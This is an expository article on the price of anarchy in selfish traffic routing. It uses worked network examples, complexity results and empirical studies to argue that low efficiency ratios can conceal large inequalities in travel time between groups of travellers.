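An equilibrium is efficient when the routes travellers choose for their own benefit also satisfy the marginal-cost condition for the optimum. The conditions for equilibrium and for the optimum both compare only routes for the same trip, because neither a traveller nor a coordinator can replace a route from West with one from East. Equality between groups depends on how travel times compare across different trips, so it can hold or fail whether or not the equilibrium is efficient.

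A small change to Pigou's example gives the remaining combination, an equilibrium that is both inefficient and unequal. Suppose two groups, each with one unit of traffic, have separate copies of Pigou's roads. The second group must also cross a stretch of road that takes T hours however heavy the traffic.

At equilibrium, the first group travels for 1 hour and the second for 1 + T, which adds up to 2 + T. At the optimum, each group averages 3/4 of an hour on its pair of roads, so the total is 1.5 + T, and

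price of anarchy = (2 + T)/(1.5 + T).

With T = 1, the price of anarchy is 1.2 and the travel times are 1 and 2 hours. As the delay grows, inequality increases and the price of anarchy falls towards 1.

| Fixed delay T (hours) | Travel times at equilibrium | Total at equilibrium | Total at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
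| 3.5 | 1 and 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 8.5 | 1 and 9.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 48.5 | 1 and 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 | 1.01 |

Selfish routing wastes the same half hour in every row. The ratio falls only because the fixed delay adds equally to both totals, which makes the same waste a smaller fraction. The network at the bottom has the lowest ratio, but its travellers waste as much time as those at the top and half of them have a far longer trip, so the last column alone could mislead a reader about which network is best.

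The bound for linear roads in the 2008 paper by Correa and colleagues depends on h, the smallest fraction of a road's equilibrium travel time that remains when the road is empty. The paper also shows that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 1/h, whatever the travel-time functions. As in the proof of the 4/3 bound, if each road's travel time were frozen at its equilibrium value, switching to the optimum's routes could not lower the total. The real times at the optimum are at least the times on empty roads, which are at least h times the frozen times. The total travel time at the optimum is therefore at least h times the total at equilibrium.

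This bound holds even for functions such as 1/(u − x), where travel time grows without limit as traffic x approaches the capacity u. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* points out that, without a condition on h, such functions can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily large. If nine tenths of the time on every road is fixed, the price of anarchy is at most 1.11, but some groups may still travel ten times as long as others.

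### The price of anarchy as an average over groups

The price of anarchy can be broken down by origin-destination pair. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the total travel times of the pairs at equilibrium, and O₁, O₂ and so on their totals at the optimum. E and O are the sums over all pairs. Then

price of anarchy = E/O = (O₁/O)·(E₁/O₁) + (O₂/O)·(E₂/O₂) + …

Each pair's ratio, such as E₁/O₁, is its travellers' time at equilibrium divided by their time at the optimum. The price of anarchy is the average of these ratios, weighted by each pair's share of the total travel time at the optimum.

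The first group's ratio is 1/0.75 = 1.33, as in Pigou's original example. The second group has a fixed delay of 8.5 hours, so its ratio is 9.5/9.25, or about 1.03. The first group accounts for only 0.75 of the 10 hours at the optimum, so its weight is 7.5%, and the weighted average is 0.075·1.33 + 0.925·1.03 = 1.05. The first group's trips take a third longer than at the optimum, but this has little effect on the price of anarchy because those trips are short.

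The weights cause a second problem with using the ratio to measure how people fare. If two groups are the same size but one travels ten times as long at the optimum, that group gets ten times the weight.

A pair's ratio can also be below 1, which means that its travellers are better off at equilibrium than at the optimum. In the earlier network with origins A and B, every trip takes 1 hour at equilibrium, while at the optimum trips from A take 1.5 hours and trips from B take 0.75. The ratios are therefore 0.67 for A and 1.33 for B. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they average to a price of anarchy of 1.07, so a small overall inefficiency combines a large gain for travellers from A with a large loss for those from B.

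The ratios of individual pairs are not always unique. Su and colleagues note that each pair has the same total travel time in every equilibrium, but its total at the optimum can depend on which travelers take which road. Suppose two equally large groups with different origins meet at a junction and continue over Pigou's two roads. At the optimum, half of all traffic uses the short road. If the coordinator reserves that road for the first group, the ratio is 2 for the first group and 1 for the second. If half of each group uses it, both ratios are 4/3. The price of anarchy is 4/3 in either case.

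Even a complete list of ratios would leave out the travel times. In the Amsterdam model before 2018, both groups have a ratio of exactly 1, but one group's trip takes 62 minutes and the other's takes 35.

### Is the difference only distance?

A defender of the price of anarchy can reply that the inequality in these examples comes from geography rather than routing. The second group in the fixed-delay example travels longer because it has farther to go. The groups' average travel times still differ by 8.5 hours at the optimum, so no coordinator could have reduced the difference much. Su and colleagues hold that different trips are incomparable, and on that view there is no unfairness here that the price of anarchy fails to measure.

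The reply is right about the fixed delay and mostly right about the metro. Before 2018, travellers from West would have taken 18 minutes longer than those from East even on empty trains. Crowding accounted for the other 9 minutes of the disparity, but rerouting could not have removed them without making things worse. If all travellers from East had made the detour through South, journeys would have averaged 67.5 minutes from West and 64.5 from East. The disparity would have shrunk to 3 minutes, but everyone would have travelled longer, and total travel time would have been 36% higher.

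However, even the 18 minutes depend on which lines the city has built as well as on geography, and the North–South line halved them. Distance can explain why passengers are not to blame for a disparity, but it doesn't determine whether a transport authority should reduce it.

The reply fails altogether when congestion creates the whole difference. Suppose two groups of one unit each work in the same town, one living in the hills and the other on the coast. Hill residents drive down their own road, which takes 2x hours when it carries x units of traffic, then cross a bridge that takes x hours. Coast residents can use the same bridge or a tunnel that takes 3x hours. Every trip would take no time on empty roads, so the two groups are equally far from town.

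At equilibrium, half the coast residents use the bridge. The bridge carries 1.5 units of traffic and the tunnel carries half a unit, and each takes 1.5 hours. Coast residents therefore travel for 1.5 hours. Hill residents travel for 3.5 hours, with 2 hours on their own road and 1.5 on the bridge.

This equilibrium is fully efficient. A road that takes ax hours has a marginal cost of 2ax, twice its travel time. If that holds on every road, routes with equal travel times also have equal marginal costs, and the equilibrium is the optimum. The same is true when all travel times have the form a·xᵖ with the same power p, since marginal cost is then p + 1 times the travel time. *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) traces this result to Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow (1969). The result holds for any number of groups of any size, so a network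 of this kind always has a price of anarchy of 1, however unequal its travel times.

### What an efficient equilibrium guarantees

If the price of anarchy is 1, the equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel time, so any rerouting that saves time for some travellers must add at least as much in total for others. People making the same trip also have equal travel times at equilibrium, so a coordinator need not choose between minimising the total and keeping those times equal.

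Rerouting can still help the worse-off group. A coordinator could move coast residents from the bridge to the tunnel, which would make the bridge faster for hill residents.

| Share of coast residents on the bridge | Hill residents (hours) | Coast residents, bridge | Coast residents, tunnel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equilibrium) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.04 |
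| 25% | 3.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 0% | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |

With the bridge reserved for hill residents, everybody travels for 3 hours. This makes the two groups perfectly equal but raises total travel time by 20%. Travel time doubles for coast residents and falls by half an hour for hill residents.

Smaller steps add much less to the total. If the coordinator moves a share d of the coast residents off the bridge, each hill resident saves d hours, while the total rises by 4d². Moving a tenth of them saves every hill resident six minutes and adds less than 1% to the total. This is because a total at its minimum barely changes when traffic shifts slightly, whereas the time on the bridge falls in direct proportion to the traffic removed. A coordinator can therefore sometimes help the worse-off group at an efficient equilibrium while adding little to the total.

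The improvement has other drawbacks. In the two middle rows, inequality between the groups falls, but coast residents making the same trip no longer take equally long. Those in the tunnel would save time by returning to the bridge, so the routing would not last without tolls or enforcement. Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how much more an hour matters to someone with a long trip than to someone with a short one, which total travel time cannot show because it weights every hour equally.

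## Does a low price of anarchy protect the traveller with the longest trip?

One way to give long trips more weight is to judge a routing only by its maximum travel time, the time of its longest trip. In an evacuation, for example, what matters most is when the last person gets out. A routing that makes this time as short as possible is a min-max routing, and comparing the equilibrium with it gives a second ratio:

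price of anarchy for the maximum = longest trip at equilibrium ÷ longest trip in a min-max routing.

Without that addition, "price of anarchy" refers to total travel time. A low price of anarchy ensures that the second ratio is low too if everyone makes the same trip, but when people make different trips, a small group can travel many times longer than necessary while the price of anarchy stays close to 1.

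### When everyone makes the same trip

Dror Weitz observed in 2001 that with one origin and one destination, any upper bound on the price of anarchy also holds for the maximum. Correa and colleagues include the argument in their 2007 paper. If the price of anarchy is at most P, then

longest trip at equilibrium = average at equilibrium ≤ P · (average at the optimum) ≤ P · (average in a min-max routing) ≤ P · (longest trip in a min-max routing).

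When all travellers share an origin and destination, their trips take equally long at equilibrium, so the longest trip equals the average. That average is at most P times the optimum's average, where P is the price of anarchy. The optimum has the lowest average of any routing, and a routing's average never exceeds its longest trip. The longest trip at equilibrium is therefore at most P times the longest trip under any other routing.

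For linear travel-time functions, selfish routing therefore makes the longest trip at most a third longer than necessary. Braess's network with the extra link reaches this limit, since everyone travels for 2 hours at equilibrium but could travel for 1.5 hours. If the price of anarchy is 1, the equilibrium is a min-max routing.

The price of anarchy can also be lower for the longest trip than for total travel time. On Pigou's two roads it is 4/3 for the total but 1 for the longest trip, because anyone whom a coordinator moves to the long road still needs an hour. It is also 1 for the longest trip on any set of parallel roads, because every other routing puts at least as much traffic on some road as the equilibrium does, and the people on that road travel at least as long as everyone did at equilibrium.

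Selfish routing can lengthen the longest trip once a journey has several stretches. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, join copies of Pigou's roads end to end. With ten copies, everyone takes every short road at equilibrium and travels for 10 hours. Suppose instead that a different tenth of the travellers takes the long road on each stretch, so that each traveller takes it once. Every short road then carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours, while the long road takes 1 hour, so everyone arrives after 9·0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who took the short road on every stretch would need 9 hours, so if drivers tolerated a route about 1% slower than the fastest, they could all save 9%.

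A min-max routing saves more but is harder to sustain. If half the travellers take the short road on odd stretches and the other half take it on even ones, everyone needs only 7.5 hours, which again gives a ratio of 4/3. But a traveller who cheated by taking the short road on every stretch would arrive after 5 hours.

When travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply, the price of anarchy for average travel time has no upper limit even on two roads, so Weitz's argument gives no bound. Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011) proved in *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* that the price of anarchy for the maximum travel time is still bounded when there is one origin and one destination. Its largest possible value is exactly n − 1, where n is the number of junctions, including the two endpoints.

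Their worst case is again a chain with two roads on each stretch. One road always takes an hour. The other, the variable road, takes no time until it carries a share (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the traffic, where n is the number of junctions, then slows down until it takes an hour when everyone uses it. With four junctions there are three stretches, and at equilibrium everyone uses the variable road on every stretch and travels for 3 hours. If a different third of the travellers takes the one-hour road on each stretch, the variable roads carry only two thirds of the traffic and take no time, so every trip takes 1 hour.

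Ordering the junctions by their travel time from the origin at equilibrium shows why the ratio cannot be higher. If the whole trip takes L hours, some pair of neighbours in this order must be at least L/(n − 1) hours apart. At equilibrium, all traffic crosses this gap exactly once. Any other routing must also get everyone across, so at least one road over the gap carries at least as much traffic as it did at equilibrium, and that road alone takes at least L/(n − 1) hours.

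These results describe steady traffic, whereas in an evacuation many people set out at once and form queues. Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025), in *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO*, study a model with queues, in which individual travellers use roads that let out a limited number of them at a time. Even people making the same trip then arrive at different times, so the first step of Weitz's argument fails. On chains of parallel roads, they proved that the last traveller arrives at most twice as late as necessary. In the worst case on such networks, this ratio is at least e/(e − 1), about 1.58. For fluid traffic, other researchers have shown that the ratio is at most 1.58 if traffic enters no faster than at the optimum, but their proof relies on a conjecture so far proved only for simple networks such as these chains.

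### Why small groups lose the guarantee

With several origin-destination pairs, groups can have different travel times at equilibrium, so the longest trip may be far above the average. Correa and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for this case. If d is the total number of travellers and dₖ the number in pair k, then

pair k's travel time at equilibrium ≤ (d/dₖ) · P · (longest trip in a min-max routing).

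The proof starts with the pair's combined travel time at equilibrium, which is dₖ times the time of each member and at most the total for all travellers. That total is at most P times the total at the optimum, and so at most P times the total in a min-max routing. In a min-max routing, the d travellers' total is at most d times the longest trip. Dividing by dₖ gives the result.

With linear functions, travellers in a pair that makes up half of all traffic travel at most 8/3 times as long as the longest trip in a min-max routing. For a pair with 1% of the traffic the factor is 133, which is a very weak guarantee. A small group adds so little to the total travel time that its trips can become very long without raising the total much.

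The same inequalities do limit how many people can be this badly off. If P is 4/3, at most about 13% of travellers can take more than ten times as long as the longest trip in a min-max routing, because otherwise their trips alone would exceed the limit on total travel time.

### A network with many origins

Correa and colleagues also constructed a network where the longest trip grows without limit, even though every travel-time function is linear. Junctions n, n − 1, …, 1 lie in a row leading to a common destination, and traffic enters at each one. At junction i, εⁱ units of traffic enter, where ε is a small number, so far fewer travellers start at each junction than at the next one closer to the destination. Two roads lead from each junction i to the next. One always takes 1 hour, and the other takes x/εⁱ hours when it carries x units of traffic.

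At equilibrium, the travellers who start at junction i fill the variable road there until it takes an hour, the same as the fixed road. Everyone from farther away uses the fixed road. Each stretch takes an hour, so a trip from junction i takes i hours.

Now suppose a coordinator sends travellers over the fixed road on their first stretch and over the variable roads after that. The variable road at junction i then carries only people from farther away, who are few compared with εⁱ, so it takes about ε hours. Each trip takes one hour on the fixed road plus about ε hours for each later stretch. With n = 10 and ε = 0.01, the times are as follows:

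| Origin | Share of all travellers | Hours at equilibrium | Hours in the other routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99% | 2 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.0099% | 3 | 1.02 |
| 5 | about 1 in 10⁸ | 5 | 1.04 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10 | 1.09 |

The longest trip falls from 10 hours to about 1.1, and nobody travels longer than before, but total travel time falls by only 1% because nearly everyone starts at junction 1 and gains nothing. Distance cannot explain the ten-hour trip, because every origin is zero hours from the destination on empty roads. The price of anarchy is about 1.33, just within the limit of 4/3 for linear functions, and most of that inefficiency comes from how the travellers at junction 1 divide between their two roads.

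The ratio for the longest trip grows without limit as more junctions are added. Weitz had already found networks with linear travel-time functions and many origin-destination pairs where this ratio is roughly half the number of junctions.

The group sizes in the table are unrealistic, because no city has a suburb with one traveller in 10¹⁸. With three origins and ε = 0.1, the effect is weaker but still considerable. The farthest origin has 0.9% of the travellers, who need 3 hours at equilibrium and 1.21 hours in the other routing.

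### One long-distance traveller

*The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) gives an example with far fewer travellers, counted one by one. A road consists of ten stretches, and one traveller crosses all of them. Each stretch also has nine local travellers who cross only that stretch. Everyone on a stretch chooses between a shortcut, which takes as many minutes as it has users, and nine separate detours, each of which takes 10 minutes for a single user.

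At equilibrium, all ten people on each stretch take the shortcut, which therefore takes 10 minutes. No one gains by switching to a detour. Each local traveller's trip takes 10 minutes, and the long-distance traveller's takes 10·10 = 100 minutes.

If the local travellers each took their own detour, they would still need 10 minutes, but the long-distance traveller would be alone on the shortcuts and would arrive after 10 minutes. One person out of 91 therefore travels ten times as long as necessary, and the other 90 could prevent this without travelling any longer themselves. They have no reason to, because a local traveller who returns to the nearly empty shortcut gets through in 2 minutes.

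The price of anarchy in this network is 4/3. Total travel time is 1,000 minutes at equilibrium and 750 at the optimum, where five people on each stretch take the shortcut. Now suppose the same city has 9,000 other travellers whose only road always takes 10 minutes. The totals become 91,000 and 90,750, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.003. The longest trip is still 100 minutes instead of 10.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that with linear functions and N travellers, the price of anarchy for the maximum can grow in proportion to the square root of N, but no faster. If everyone makes the same trip, it is at most 5/2. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (Chen, Doerr and colleagues, 2012) showed that on a ring-shaped network with linear functions, the ratio is at most 2 even when people make different trips.

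Su and colleagues object to measures that depend on one outlier, and their objection applies here too, since a single person determines the longest trip in a city of 9,091. The objection would be a strong reason to ignore that person if shortening the trip delayed many others. In this example it delays nobody, so the small number of people affected is a weak reason to leave the traffic as it is.

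### Exponential growth with two groups

With steep travel-time functions, the difference between one origin-destination pair and several is much greater. Lin and colleagues found networks with n junctions and only two pairs where the price of anarchy for the maximum travel time grows exponentially with n, whereas for a single pair it is at most n − 1.

In these networks, two groups of one unit each have routes that cross repeatedly. Certain roads take no time while they carry at most one unit, but become very slow when they carry slightly more. Without one particular extra road, the groups don't delay each other, and their trips take 1 hour and 0 hours. The extra road draws part of the first group onto a road that the second group needs. As that road slows down, part of the second group moves to a road that the first group needs, and these shifts continue through the network. The delays on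 successive roads follow the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it.

The extra road raises the two travel times to 9 and 13 hours in the network with 20 junctions, and to 6,766 and 10,946 hours in the one with 48. Lin and colleagues also proved an upper bound exponential in the size of the network, so for a fixed number of pairs no network can be much worse.

This is an extreme form of Braess's paradox, and it depends on roads that go from free-flowing to almost impassable when traffic rises very slightly. Everyone is much worse off, so the price of anarchy for total travel time is also enormous, and a planner would notice the problem. Networks with linear functions are more troubling because their total travel time looks acceptable.

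### Finding a min-max routing

A planner who wants to make the longest trip as short as possible could try to compute a min-max routing. Correa and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even with one origin, one destination and linear travel-time functions. Equilibria are much easier to compute, and so are optima for the usual travel-time functions.

Their proof uses Partition, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. For each number q on the list, the network has a stretch with two roads. One always takes q hours, and the other takes q·x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. These are Pigou's roads with every time multiplied by q. The stretches run end to end.

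Let S be the sum of the list. The average trip takes at least 3S/4 hours, and takes exactly that only if the traffic divides evenly on every stretch. If the longest trip also takes 3S/4 hours, then every trip does, because any faster trip would bring the average below 3S/4. The traffic therefore divides evenly, and a traveller spends q/2 hours on a stretch by the variable road or q hours by the fixed road. These times add up to 3S/4 only if the numbers for the stretches travelled by variable road have the same sum as the numbers for the rest, so the traveller's route solves the Partition problem.

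Conversely, any solution to Partition gives a routing that gets everyone there in 3S/4 hours. For the list 1, 2, 3, half the travellers can use the variable road on the third stretch only and need 1 + 2 + 3/2 = 4.5 hours. The others use it on the first two stretches and need 1/2 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 hours. For the list 1, 2, 4, whose sum is odd, no routing gets everyone there in 3S/4 = 5.25 hours. A method that could always minimise the longest trip could therefore solve Partition.

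Every road here carries half the traffic. The hard part is combining the roads into routes. If the same people got the fixed road on all three stretches, they would travel for 6 hours instead of 4.5, while the total travel time would stay the same.

According to *The Complexity of Optimizing Atomic Congestion* (2023), the problem remains NP-hard when travellers are counted one by one, even if each road has room for only one traveller and the network is a tree. With one origin and one destination, however, a planner can use the equilibrium instead. It is easy to compute, and with linear functions its longest trip is at most a third longer than the best possible.

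### Shortening the longest trip can require inequality

A min-max routing, which puts the worst-off traveller first, can also be fair. With linear travel-time functions and a single origin-destination pair, there is always one that gives all travellers the same travel time. Unlike an equilibrium, it may leave faster routes unused, such as the route over the extra link in Braess's network.

Curved travel-time functions can make equality impossible. Correa and colleagues give an example with two stretches in a row. Each has a fast road that takes x² hours and a slow road that takes 1.5x² + 1 hours, where x is the share of travellers using that road. At equilibrium everyone takes the fast roads and travels for 2 hours. If half the travellers take the slow road on the first stretch and the other half take it on the second, every trip takes 0.25 + 1.375 = 1.625 hours, the shortest equal travel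 time possible.

Letting a fifth of the travellers use a fast road twice improves on this. The other four fifths divide as before and now need 0.36 + 1.24 = 1.6 hours, while that fifth needs only 0.72. The slow roads become less crowded, which helps people with the longer trip more than the extra traffic on the fast roads hurts them.

| Routing | Longest trip (hours) | Average trip (hours) | Loaded unfairness |
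|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Best routing with equal times | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1 |
| Min-max routing | 1.60 | 1.42 | 2.22 |
| Optimum, nobody takes both slow roads | 1.62 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| Optimum, some take both slow roads | 2.29 | 1.37 | 2.40 |

Someone who cares only about the worst-off traveller should prefer the min-max routing to equal times, since even the slowest travellers gain from the inequality. However, they gain only a minute and a half, while others arrive in less than half the time. The optimum is a strong alternative if the coordinator assigns routes well. Its longest trip is then about a minute longer than in the min-max routing, but its average is lower and its travel times are less unequal.

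The inequality can be much larger with steeper functions. For polynomials of degree p, Correa and colleagues constructed networks where the slowest travellers in the only min-max routing take almost 2ᵖ times as long as the fastest, or nearly 16 times as long when p is 4. They knew of no upper limit on this ratio.

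## What do prices of anarchy measured on real networks leave out?

Researchers have estimated the price of anarchy for several real networks. Most of their estimates lie between 1 and 1.5, well below the worst cases for similar travel-time functions. Of the studies below, only the one that followed students in Singapore compares individual people's travel times.

### Estimates for road networks

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) simulated car trips in Boston, London and New York. For Boston, they used 246 one-way stretches of main road, with lengths and lane counts from Google Maps. They sent all traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and varied the number of cars. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. The highest values were 1.28 for one trip in New York and 1.24 for one in London.

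These simulations have a single origin and destination, so everyone's travel time is the same at equilibrium. They could still be used to measure how unequal travel times would be at the optimum. Comparing neighbourhoods would require including other trips through the same streets.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, instead used the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts, measured for every minute of 2012. They converted the speeds into traffic, assumed that this traffic was an equilibrium, and estimated the travel-time function and the numbers of trips that best explained it. Then they calculated the optimum for those trips. On three highway networks of different sizes, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 in April 2012. On the middle-sized network, afternoon values ranged from close to 1 to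 more than 2.2, depending on the day.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 34 zones. Most, but not all, would have a lower total travel time at the optimum. However, each zone's total includes all the time that anyone spends on roads touching it, so a suburb beside a busy highway can have a high total even if its residents rarely drive. They had estimated the trips between all 1,122 pairs of zones, so they could have calculated every pair's travel time at equilibrium and shown which places have the longest trips.

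The price of anarchy estimated for Sioux Falls is much lower, at about 1.005. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) calculated it in *When is selfish routing bad?* for the network's usual level of traffic, limiting each origin-destination pair to its five shortest routes. They report one ratio for all 528 pairs together, although the same calculation gives a travel time for each pair.

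Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, again used the Sioux Falls network and varied the demand between single pairs of junctions. The price of anarchy changes smoothly except at kinks, where some group of drivers starts or stops using a route. That group may not be the one that grew. When Wang and colleagues added drivers from junction 10 to junction 16, those drivers all stayed on the direct road, but drivers from 4 to 16 stopped using one of their three routes. With slightly more traffic, drivers from 10 to 7 began to use a second route.

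### Light and heavy traffic

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in Boston, London and New York, where the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. A version of Pigou's example from Youn and colleagues helps explain why. Drivers can cross a bridge, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, or use a freeway that always takes 10 minutes.

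At equilibrium, drivers take the bridge until crossing it takes 10 minutes, and any others take the freeway. A coordinator would send only 5 drivers over the bridge, because each additional one would add more than 10 minutes to the total travel time on it.

| Drivers | Total at equilibrium | Total at the optimum | Wasted minutes | Price of anarchy | Loaded unfairness at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
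| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 55 | 9 | 1.16 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 20 | 200 | 175 | 25 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 975 | 25 | 1.03 | 2 |

With 4 drivers, everyone takes the bridge with or without a coordinator. With 100, nearly everyone has to use the freeway, so the coordinator can still save only 25 minutes in total. The optimum does not become more equal as the price of anarchy falls, since 5 drivers would still arrive in half the time of the other 95.

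With linear functions, the equilibrium minimises the sum of ax²/2 + bx over all roads, and the optimum minimises the sum of ax² + bx. In light traffic the bx terms dominate, and they are the same in both sums, so nearly the same routing minimises both. This is also true in heavy traffic, where the x² terms dominate, because those in one sum are exactly twice those in the other. Youn and colleagues therefore expect the ratio to peak where ax and b are about equal, which is where congestion roughly doubles the time on an empty road.

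Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, on any network with polynomial travel-time functions, if each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. If every pair also has a single fastest route on empty roads, the price of anarchy is exactly 1 below some level of demand. In Sioux Falls it is 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, a tenth of the usual traffic.

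If the shares aren't fixed, the price of anarchy can stay at 4/3 however heavy total traffic becomes. This happens when one unit of traffic uses Pigou's roads while a second group, whose only road takes no time, grows without limit. Shares do change in real cities, where trips to the centre grow more at rush hour than trips between suburbs.

For functions other than polynomials, growth has to be regular, meaning that doubling the traffic must multiply the travel time by a factor that approaches a fixed value as traffic grows. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues constructed an example with three parallel roads whose travel times rise smoothly but violate this condition, and the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic. For a single origin and destination, *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) gives a simpler condition for heavy traffic. It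 is enough that one route's travel time has an upper limit, as on the freeway above.

With several groups, the theorem requires regular growth only for the group whose trips become slowest, because that group dominates the total travel time. The limit therefore does not guarantee efficient trips for every group. Suppose one group uses the three irregular roads, where travel time grows roughly like x², and another uses a separate road where travel time is x³. In heavy traffic, the price of anarchy for the whole network tends to 1, but the first group's own ratio does not.

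Wang and colleagues give an example with three groups of travellers and three towns, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take x minutes when carrying x travellers, and a direct road from A to C takes x + 90 minutes. Only travellers from A to C have a choice of route. The table below gives travel times at three levels of demand, with the relative sizes of the groups unchanged. The groups are listed in the order A to B, A to C, B to C.

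| Travellers | Minutes at equilibrium | Minutes at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 10 | 15, 30, 15 | 15, 30, 15 | 1.00 |
| 30, 15, 30 | 45, 90, 45 | 30, 105, 30 | 1.20 |
| 80, 40, 80 | 80, 130, 80 | 80, 130, 80 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, travellers from A to C all go through B. A coordinator would send them down the direct road, which would make each of their trips 15 minutes longer and everyone else's 15 minutes shorter. In the last row, the other roads are so full that travellers from A to C choose the direct road on their own. The ratio falls from 1.2 to 1 as traffic grows, even though every group's trip becomes much longer.

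### How assumptions affect the estimates

The choice of travel-time function can change the price of anarchy considerably. Youn and colleagues set travel time at 1 + 0.2·(x/C)¹⁰ times the time on an empty road, where x is traffic flow and C is capacity. At twice capacity, a trip takes about 206 times as long as on an empty road, compared with 3.4 times under the planners' usual curve. Steeper curves allow a higher price of anarchy, so the difference between Boston and Sioux Falls may come as much from the curves as from the streets. Zhang and colleagues estimated the curve from their data and found that travel times responded more strongly to traffic at peak hours than at other times.

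Errors in estimated demand can also distort the price of anarchy. Zhang and colleagues calculated total travel time at equilibrium from observed traffic, but calculated the optimal total from their estimate of how many people travel between each pair of places. If such an estimate missed a tenth of the trips, the ratio would be about 1.11 even on uncongested roads, where a coordinator could save no time. They caution that all their results are estimates because of inaccuracies in the data and models.

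They also averaged the traffic over each afternoon peak before calculating the ratio, which can make it too high or too low. Suppose the bridge and freeway serve 5 drivers in one hour and 15 in the next. Total travel time over the two hours is 175 minutes at equilibrium and 150 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.17. Using the average demand of 10 drivers would give 1.33. If demand is instead 2.5 and then 7.5, the true ratio is 1.11, but the average of 5 gives exactly 1. Monthly averages combine even more varied conditions. Some of the highways were badly congested on the afternoon of Wednesday 18 April 2012, but almost none were on the Sunday before.

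Any total also depends on how planners weigh one group's time against another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* models Zurich with 525 roads and 14,178 trips, and shows that the price of anarchy changes with the assumptions about whether and how planners can compare different groups' gains and losses. The other studies add up everyone's minutes, which assumes that a minute counts the same for every group.

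### Students in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data from 15,875 students who carried sensors for up to four days. The sensors recorded their location every 13 seconds. From these records, the researchers reconstructed morning trips from home to school. They divided the recorded travel times by Google's estimates of how long the same trips would take without traffic or waiting. No coordinator could make the trips faster than that, so this ratio is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. It was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. An earlier version, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), put the price of anarchy itself between 1.11 and 1.22.

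Students who travel by car have shorter trips than those who take public transport, despite their higher ratio. In ideal conditions, their trips would take about 12 minutes, compared with 28 by public transport, even though the distances are similar. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 22 minutes by car and 33 by public transport.

Monnot and colleagues also compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes and went to the same school. In the more than 1,400 groups that included both car and public transport users, the fastest student usually came by car. Public transport users took about 25 minutes on average, 8.5 minutes longer than the fastest car user in their group. Many of them could not simply switch to a car, since in Singapore the licence to own one often costs more than the car.

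Travel times still differed among students using the same kind of transport. On average, the other students in each group took 6 minutes longer than the fastest, while a typical trip took 29 minutes. One in twenty took over 22 minutes longer. At equilibrium these differences would be close to zero, so real commuters only approximate the model's equal times for the same trip.

Some of the lost time may be bad luck on a particular day. In 113 of the 230 groups observed on at least two days, the same student was always fastest. Monnot and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, but the groups averaged only about 2.5 members, and if two students are equally fast, the same one will be fastest on both of two days half the time by chance. If luck explains most of the differences, they should largely even out over a school year. The sensors also recorded where each student lived, so researchers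 could use the data to check whether some neighbourhoods have longer trips or lose more time to congestion.

### Short delays and overloaded links

*On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2004) simulated data traffic on the backbone of a large internet provider, on maps of nine other providers' networks and on random networks. The simulations used estimates of the large provider's real traffic from three hours in November 2002, and covered five delay functions and a wide range of loads. Average delay under selfish routing was usually almost the same as at the optimum and never more than 30% higher.

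They suggest two reasons. The worst cases need a fast link with little capacity beside a slow link with plenty, which is uncommon in these networks. Providers also build in spare capacity, so only a few links become congested.

Selfish routing did much worse on the load of the busiest link. On the network of the provider Exodus, that load was 40% higher under selfish routing than at the optimum, and 80% higher than under the provider's usual kind of routing, which spreads traffic to avoid overloads. A measure of network cost that penalises heavily loaded links was more than ten times as high under selfish routing as under either alternative.

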